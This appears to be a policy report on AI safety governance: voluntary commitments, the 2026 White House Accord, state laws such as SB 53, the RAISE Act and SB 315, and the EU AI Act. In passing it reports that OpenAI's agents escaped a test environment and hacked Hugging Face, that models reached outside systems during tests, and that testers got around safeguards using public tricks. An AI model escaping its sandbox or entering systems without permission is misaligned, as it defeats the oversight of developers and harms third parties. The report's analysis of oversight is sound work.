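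Employees may know things that no test would reveal, such as whether a manager told the team to stop looking for flaws. OpenAI used to tell departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists reported it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

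The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who learned that the company had sent reviewers the wrong model would have to rely on more general laws. A review arrangement could fill this gap by protecting all staff and contractors who report to the review body. It might also need to offer financial rewards, since an employee who reports could be giving up a well-paid career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays successful informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rewards would attract some false or exaggerated reports, so the review body should look for supporting evidence before acting on one.

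How soon a company must report an incident depends heavily on when the reporting period starts. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July and published a notice the next day (OpenAI, 2026). A 72-hour deadline that ran from the start of the attack would have expired a week before the notice. A deadline that ran from the day OpenAI confirmed its agents' role might not have expired by then, but such a rule favours companies that monitor their agents badly or are slow to confirm a suspicion. A better rule would require a brief first report as soon as staff reasonably suspect a serious incident. The report should give the date of the incident and the date when anyone at the company first noticed signs of it.

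Published dissent helps when people with access to the evidence disagree about what it means. A member of a review body who thinks her colleagues have applied the standard unfairly could publish a short minority opinion, as judges do. Evaluators could publicly dispute a company's redactions, as METR can with Anthropic's. Government experts need similar freedom. If CAISI had published its own view of Fable 5's safeguards in June, people could have seen whether it supported Lutnick's order.

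### Making bad faith costly

A developer that passes every check may care about safety, or it may just prepare well. Suppose a sincere developer passes 95 per cent of announced checks and an opportunistic one passes 90 per cent. A reviewer who starts out thinking the two types are equally likely should put the chance of sincerity at only 63 per cent after ten passes in a row. If the opportunist passes just 40 per cent of checks it doesn't expect, while the sincere developer still passes 95 per cent, passing a single surprise check raises the estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. Surprise checks are therefore much more informative. But an opportunist that learns to expect them at any time may behave well only for that reason, and stop when a release is valuable enough.

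The arrangement can work even if the parties are insincere, as long as they expect to lose more by concealing information than by disclosing it. As with a developer tempted to break a promise to wait, the expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If surprise tests and protected whistleblowers double that chance, a penalty half as large is enough.

Even so, few regulators could collect fines large enough to outweigh billions of dollars in sales, so the terms should include other penalties. If a developer withholds a record, the reviewer could assume it was unfavourable, much as US courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. An approval could lapse if the released model differs materially from the one the reviewer tested. A company caught hiding results could lose access to faster reviews for its next few models, and the delay would hurt it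 more when competition was closer.

These penalties should be far heavier for concealment than for the original fault, or developers will learn to run fewer tests. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional rule-breaking to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided there was no crime or accident. Similarly, an AI developer that promptly reported a skipped test could expect to run it and face no fine.

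A regulator that misuses its power should face a penalty too. An emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless officials had shown the developer their evidence and tested comparable models from its rivals. In Anthropic's case, the government would have had to do both by 26 June or let Fable 5 return. A court could also make the government pay compensation, but officials who feared a multibillion-dollar bill might not act in a real emergency. Automatic expiry is therefore probably the better penalty.

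## What have the voluntary arrangements promised and delivered?

The voluntary arrangements that developers have joined since 2023 carry no such penalties. They depend on companies keeping their promises and on outsiders noticing when they don't. Outsiders have found some promises much easier to check than others.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

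Four of the commitments covered model safety and security. The companies promised to test their models for faults by having insiders and outsiders attack them, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

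The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies satisfied each one. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

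The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. The early signatories may have taken the commitments more seriously, or they may just be companies that publish more about their models.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks without making any such models. Without that commitment, the overall average drops to about 47 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

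A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company could have kept it and still scored zero, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security also has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for protecting weights, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

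The study can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twenty companies eventually signed, including three from China. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. If they couldn't keep a model's risk below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). As written, this promise is stronger than anything in the White House commitments,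 and it could require the six-week delay in the simple case. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave higher marks for firm promises than for phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18 per cent, and no company scored above 34 per cent.

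Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is held to the standards of much older ones. But most companies could have tripled their scores by copying the best existing answer to each criterion, which would have earned them 54 per cent. The results call for some caution because SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and because SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

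Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | Strength of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns of scores measure different things, so the lower scores in the second don't mean that the companies behaved worse. The first study measured whether companies could show that they had done what they promised, which is close to a test of compliance. The second measured how much they promised in their frameworks, judged by the standards of other dangerous industries, which is closer to a test of adequacy. The two rankings are similar, but both studies reward companies that write a lot down, so the similarity may reflect documentation as much as safety.

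### Which promises were broken?

The clearest breaches are failures to publish promised documents. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Stelling and colleagues name only six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed at Seoul but appear on neither of SaferAI's lists.

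SpaceXAI, then called xAI, also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. It published a card that August, so people who wanted to know whether the model was safe to use went several weeks without the promised results.

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by relying on its wording. The original White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI already sold stronger models, so it could reasonably argue that it had kept its word, even if customers expected a report with every new model.

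Some promises were too vague to break. The White House signatories promised to protect children, but the text didn't say what that involved. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection charities, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse images. They credited any constructive step because a stricter reading would have meant inventing a promise the companies hadn't made.

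The same weakness affects the Seoul promise not to deploy. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Suppose the developer in the simple case has promised not to release a model that poses a "severe" risk. It can say that one known hole in its safeguards doesn't make the risk severe, and nobody can prove otherwise. A promise not to release if testers get past the safeguards in more than 2 per cent of attempts would be more useful, because it would be much clearer whether the developer had broken it.

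Companies can also change a promise before they have to keep it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, including some for cyber skills. Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published the following month, left them out. The thresholds may have been badly chosen. Anthropic publicly explained why it dropped its pledge to pause, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Companies could publish a list of changes with every new version of a framework and continue to apply the old version to any model they had already begun to test.

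### Tests by government institutes

Some companies have let government scientists examine their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Wang and colleagues studied 16 companies and found public evidence of sharing confidential information with the government for only these two. Britain's AI Security Institute obtained similar access after the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers supported testing before release.

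Under these agreements, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before each was released. The American testers got around Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks, a weakness it shared with other models of the time.

The tests have also led to fixes. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Private testing like this may prevent more harm than a critical report published too late to affect a release.

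The published findings have tended to appear after the model went on sale. The report on Claude came out 28 days after release, and the one on o1 13 days after. The British results on GPT-6 Astra also appeared after the rollout had begun. Until then, customers had to decide whether to use each model without the institutes' findings. Neither institute could have stopped a release, because the developers had agreed only to let them examine the models.

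### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on access to new AI models on 2 June 2026. Under the system that followed, developers can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it publicly. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as part of a programme that included removing "onerous regulations" and protecting companies from differing state laws.

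The order left developers unsure what the government wanted from them. In early August, officials called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to clear this up. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. In September, a CNN report carried by Scripps News said that the government had still not disclosed which models were eligible or how the review worked.

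Keeping the rulebook private may be justified where it describes how officials test models for weapons skills. Secrecy is harder to defend for basic facts such as which models qualify, because companies outside the meeting can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Outsiders also can't judge compliance. If a developer released a model without offering it to the government, they wouldn't know whether the developer had ignored the order or the order didn't cover that model.

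The suspension of Fable 5, ten days after Trump signed the order, made the system look less voluntary. If developers now submit models early for fear of a similar suspension, officials get the access they want, but nobody learns how many companies would cooperate without the threat.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

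1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
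4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer reflects events that summer, when several signatories disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard points out. It doesn't set a penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

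On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the commission's chairman and the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is the closest thing the Accord has to an outside supervisor, but the Accord gives it no powers over the companies.

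Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments. The Accord covers the leading American developers, but it has less than a third as many corporate signatories as the Seoul commitments and none from China.

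### The dates set on 3 December

The Accord originally contained no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting a Semafor report, describes these as central goals of a nonbinding accord.

By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies should also announce "a roadmap and timeline" by then for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for their controls. CNA reports that, under the same statement, each company "will aim" to have an independent board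 committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord, so a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would not have broken that promise.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is slightly odd because an auditor's job is to compare what a company does with a standard. This could be useful if the auditors get to comment on the drafts, but it could also let a company write standards that fit its own existing methods or the auditor's. The board committee might also meet before the standards are ready, and would then have little to review.

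Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that no deadline applies to finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, schedule the audit for the following autumn and still be on time.

### Is the Accord worth having?

The Accord's clearest advantage is speed. If the companies meet the first deadline, each will have an external auditor about three months after signing. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, large developers would still have another year to hire theirs. Several generations of models could appear in the meantime, and even a weak audit might catch a serious fault in one of them.

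The Accord also got fierce rivals to sign the same text. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies had no consensus on standards, and Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump that summer against an industry standards body, according to Scripps News. Two weeks after Johnson's remark, Zuckerberg signed the Accord. Duball quotes him calling it "a start". All six companies now accept that outsiders should check their controls, so any of them will find it harder to argue that outside checks are impossible. But none of them promised to delay anything, and they probably found it easy to agree because the text requires so little.

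A voluntary promise can become the basis for a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The Seoul commitments are an encouraging precedent. Within about a year and a half, California and the European Union had adopted rules that refer to the kind of safety framework companies had promised at Seoul, so developers had done some of the work before the law required it.

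A voluntary arrangement can also reduce the pressure for a law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. So far, signing hasn't stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from asking for legislation, which both did again on 30 November. The greater danger is probably that members of Congress who are reluctant to regulate will point to the Accord as a reason to wait.

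The most serious weakness is in the third layer, because each company chooses its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, who falsely passed most of the factories that broke the pollution limit. The AI companies care more about their reputations than most factories do, and some may choose demanding auditors, but the Accord doesn't require them to.

The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the Accord doesn't require the company to publish them. The committee's power to act on a bad report depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who tries to overrule him. A committee in that position can still ask awkward questions and record its objections in the minutes, which might matter in a later lawsuit, but it can't hold back a model for long if he wants to release it.

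In the simple case, the auditor would find that the safeguards don't fully work because testers have found a way around them. The auditor would tell the board committee, which would have to make sure that the engineers fixed the problem. But the Accord doesn't set a deadline for the fix or say whether the model's release must wait for it. The company could release the model immediately, without anyone outside being able to stop it, fix the safeguards six weeks later and claim with some justification to have followed all four layers.

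### What would count as delivery in early 2027?

A company could technically meet every deadline without making its models any safer. For each promise, the table lists the least that might satisfy it and what would be better evidence.

| Promise | Date | The least that might satisfy it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | A new name for an existing team | A named head who reports directly to the board committee |
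| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract with any consultancy | Published terms on payment, access, dismissal and the right to publish |
| Roadmap for controls | 31 December 2026 | A page of intentions | A date for each control, and a way to tell whether it works |
| Minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | A description of what the company already does | Requirements precise enough for an outsider to find a breach |
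| Board committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | An attempt to hold one | The members' names and a summary of what they told managers to change |

Five promises by six companies make only 30 entries, so a researcher could score them all in February. The scores should separate a broken promise from a lack of public evidence, which the study of the 2023 commitments had to combine. Companies that want credit can make the job easy by publishing the documents.

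The scores should also account for what each company was doing before. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outside evaluators in by November, and could probably present one of them as the auditor the Accord requires. That would be legitimate, but the Accord would have added little. A first credible auditor at Meta or SpaceXAI would be a bigger change.

By spring, the auditors should have something to report. A published summary that described a real fault, and how the company fixed it, would be better evidence that the Accord was working than a clean report from an auditor whose access nobody could check. A company restricting or postponing a release because of its auditor's findings would be stronger evidence still. A delay alone wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone signed the Accord. The company would need to say what the auditor found and what its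 own plans were before the finding.

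## What do the binding arrangements require, and how are they enforced?

A company that ignores the White House Accord faces no penalty. California can already fine a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union can go further and take a dangerous model off the market.

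A law can make a developer publish its safeguards, follow them, let outsiders review them, or get approval before release. None of the four laws in the table requires approval. China comes closer, because many companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the process focuses heavily on political content.

| Law | Publish safeguards? | Follow them? | Outside review? | Approval before release? | Maximum fine |
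|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 | No | Higher for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Mostly to officials, not the public | Must reduce serious risks, whatever its framework promises | Officials can test the model | No, but officials can restrict or withdraw it | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

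### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, review safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use, and use third parties to assess risks. But the Act doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this, so a developer that rarely used outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

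In the simple case, the developer would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day of release, but whether it could release the model at all would depend on its own framework. Breaking a precise promise, such as a 2 per cent limit on how often testers get past the safeguards, would be a clear violation. A promise of "adequate" safeguards would be much harder to enforce, so the Act gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

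Developers can also change their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a materially changed version and their reasons, and the Act doesn't expressly delay the change until publication. A company could try to drop the 2 per cent limit, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied, but a rule that changes take effect only on publication would settle the question.

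Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 billion by releasing early. It would have to expect 2,000 maximum penalties before the fines alone deterred it, so bad publicity and other lawsuits probably matter more. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A newcomer with a frontier model and little revenue must still publish a basic report on it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

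Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is physically hurt, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, might not meet either test. It could still count under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

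### New York's version

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger law that would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leaves out the ban and copies most of California's Act, including both thresholds. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and model reports as identical.

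New York handles incidents better than California does. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules on what developers must disclose.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The Act doesn't let the office reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

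### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, follows the same template but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other state had required such audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

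Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to verification. The audit fills a gap, because an attorney general in California or New York has no routine way to find out whether a company is following its framework. But an audit of compliance won't show that the framework is good enough, and because audits are yearly, a developer might release a model just after one and replace it before the next.

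OpenAI supports the shared state template as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Near-identical laws save companies work, but any weakness in the template, such as the narrow definition of an incident, is likely to appear in all three states' laws. The FRONTIER Act would override much of this state legislation if Congress passed it.

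### The EU AI Act

The European Union applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, new versions of a dangerous model will need less computation, and the EU's rule would keep covering them for about two years longer than the American rules. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which no regulator in the three states can do.

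Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Unlike the American laws, the Act imposes these duties regardless of what a developer has promised, so a developer can't avoid them by writing a weak safety framework.

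The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. That is still less than the $2 billion gain from an early release, and the maximum fine exceeds $2 billion only if turnover is above about $67 billion. A fine also deters less if the developer thinks it may avoid being fined.

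These powers still work mainly after release. In the simple case, the AI Office would have to learn about the hole, evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it could order the developer to reduce the risk. That could easily take six weeks. The AI Office could then withdraw the model, but this would have little effect if the developer had already published the weights.

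The enforcement powers had been in effect for only four months in early December, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A case opened on the first day would probably still be in the evidence-gathering stage, so it is too early to tell how strict the AI Office will be.

### A voluntary code with legal duties beneath it

The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that it may ask them for more information.

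The Code's chapter on safety and security is in some ways stricter than the state laws. A signatory must decide what level of risk it will accept and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. It must also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Deadlines for a first report on an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

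The developer still sets its own acceptable level of risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can now challenge that choice. If a developer reported that the risk was acceptable despite a known gap in its safeguards, officials could ask for its reasoning and test the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among more than 20 companies on the Commission's list of signatories of the Code in August 2025. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta can therefore use its own methods to comply with the Act, but it is subject to the same fines.

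The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This was a sensible way to encourage companies to sign, since otherwise the ones that promised most would have been the first to fall short. But it also makes a company's 2025 signature weak evidence of how it will behave now that it can be fined.

### California's laws on reviewers

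On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about organisations that review AI. SB 813 lets the state designate its own independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 regulates auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application process. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant

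- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the basis for its methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest; and
- is free from the control of the company it assesses, and doesn't depend on that company for its operations or management.

An IVO may accept payment from the company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Factories in Gujarat also paid their auditors directly, and the auditors misled the regulator. The agency could set a stricter rule, because the law only tells it what to consider "at a minimum". It must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they would also help choose the standards for those who may review their employers.

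Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. The early 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), developers would have received civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the presumption, unlike under immunity, a victim could still have won with strong enough evidence of carelessness.

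Lawmakers later dropped this protection and proposed a state commission on AI standards instead. In one version, the commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding ones for systems that far exceeded legal requirements, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no commission and provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI.

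Removing the legal protection was probably right. A developer would have had good reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and victims would have had to overcome the certificate in court. But the protection was also the bill's main incentive for developers to participate. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the result as a voluntary framework. Developers may still hire IVOs to reassure customers, insurers or a future jury, though a careful company gains more from this than one that expects a bad report.

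AB 1405 has more force. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors must not review their own work or have any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign anyone who, within the past year, worked for the client in an important role related to the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit, but lawmakers dropped an earlier ban on taking one for 12 months afterwards. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

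In its report, an auditor must also describe any important gaps in its access and suggest fixes for the faults it finds. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

The rule on business relationships could affect a company like Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic through Faculty and also has a joint business group with Anthropic. But the rule would apply only if the evaluation work counted as an audit under state law, and not before 2029. Illinois's mandatory audits will begin a year before California's rules for auditors take effect.

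### From promise to duty

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it bind developers directly to their frameworks by making it a violation to depart from them. Under the EU AI Act, if a developer offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

A promise can also become enforceable under laws that aren't specific to AI, such as the American state and federal laws that forbid businesses to mislead consumers. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model in a secure environment, knowing that it doesn't. The government need not show that the company had a duty to do so, because the false statement is itself the violation. But a company can avoid liability under these laws by saying less about its safety practices.

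SB 53 has its own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer that honestly missed a hole in its safeguards, but probably not one that called its safeguards secure after reading about the hole in its testers' report.

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law on deceptive trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and also alleges negligence and fraud. The Florida Attorney General's Office claims that OpenAI ignored experts' warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. These allegations concern harm to users, including self-harm, more than catastrophic risk.

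When a company sells shares to the public, US securities law also lets investors sue over a materially false statement in its prospectus. Anthropic's statements about safety in its prospectus may therefore carry more legal weight than the same words on its blog. But investors would sue for their own losses, which depend on the share price and may have little to do with the danger to the public.

Finally, a developer can make its promise in a contract. A hospital could buy a model only if the developer agreed to keep certain safeguards, then sue if the developer removed them. A government can bargain in the same way when a company needs its consent, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The agreement behind OpenAI's safety committee is binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging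 Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A contract can demand more than any current statute does, but usually only those who signed it can enforce it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Both sides agree that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, but they disagree about whether OpenAI broke the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

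California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, so they aren't limited by its narrow definition of an incident.

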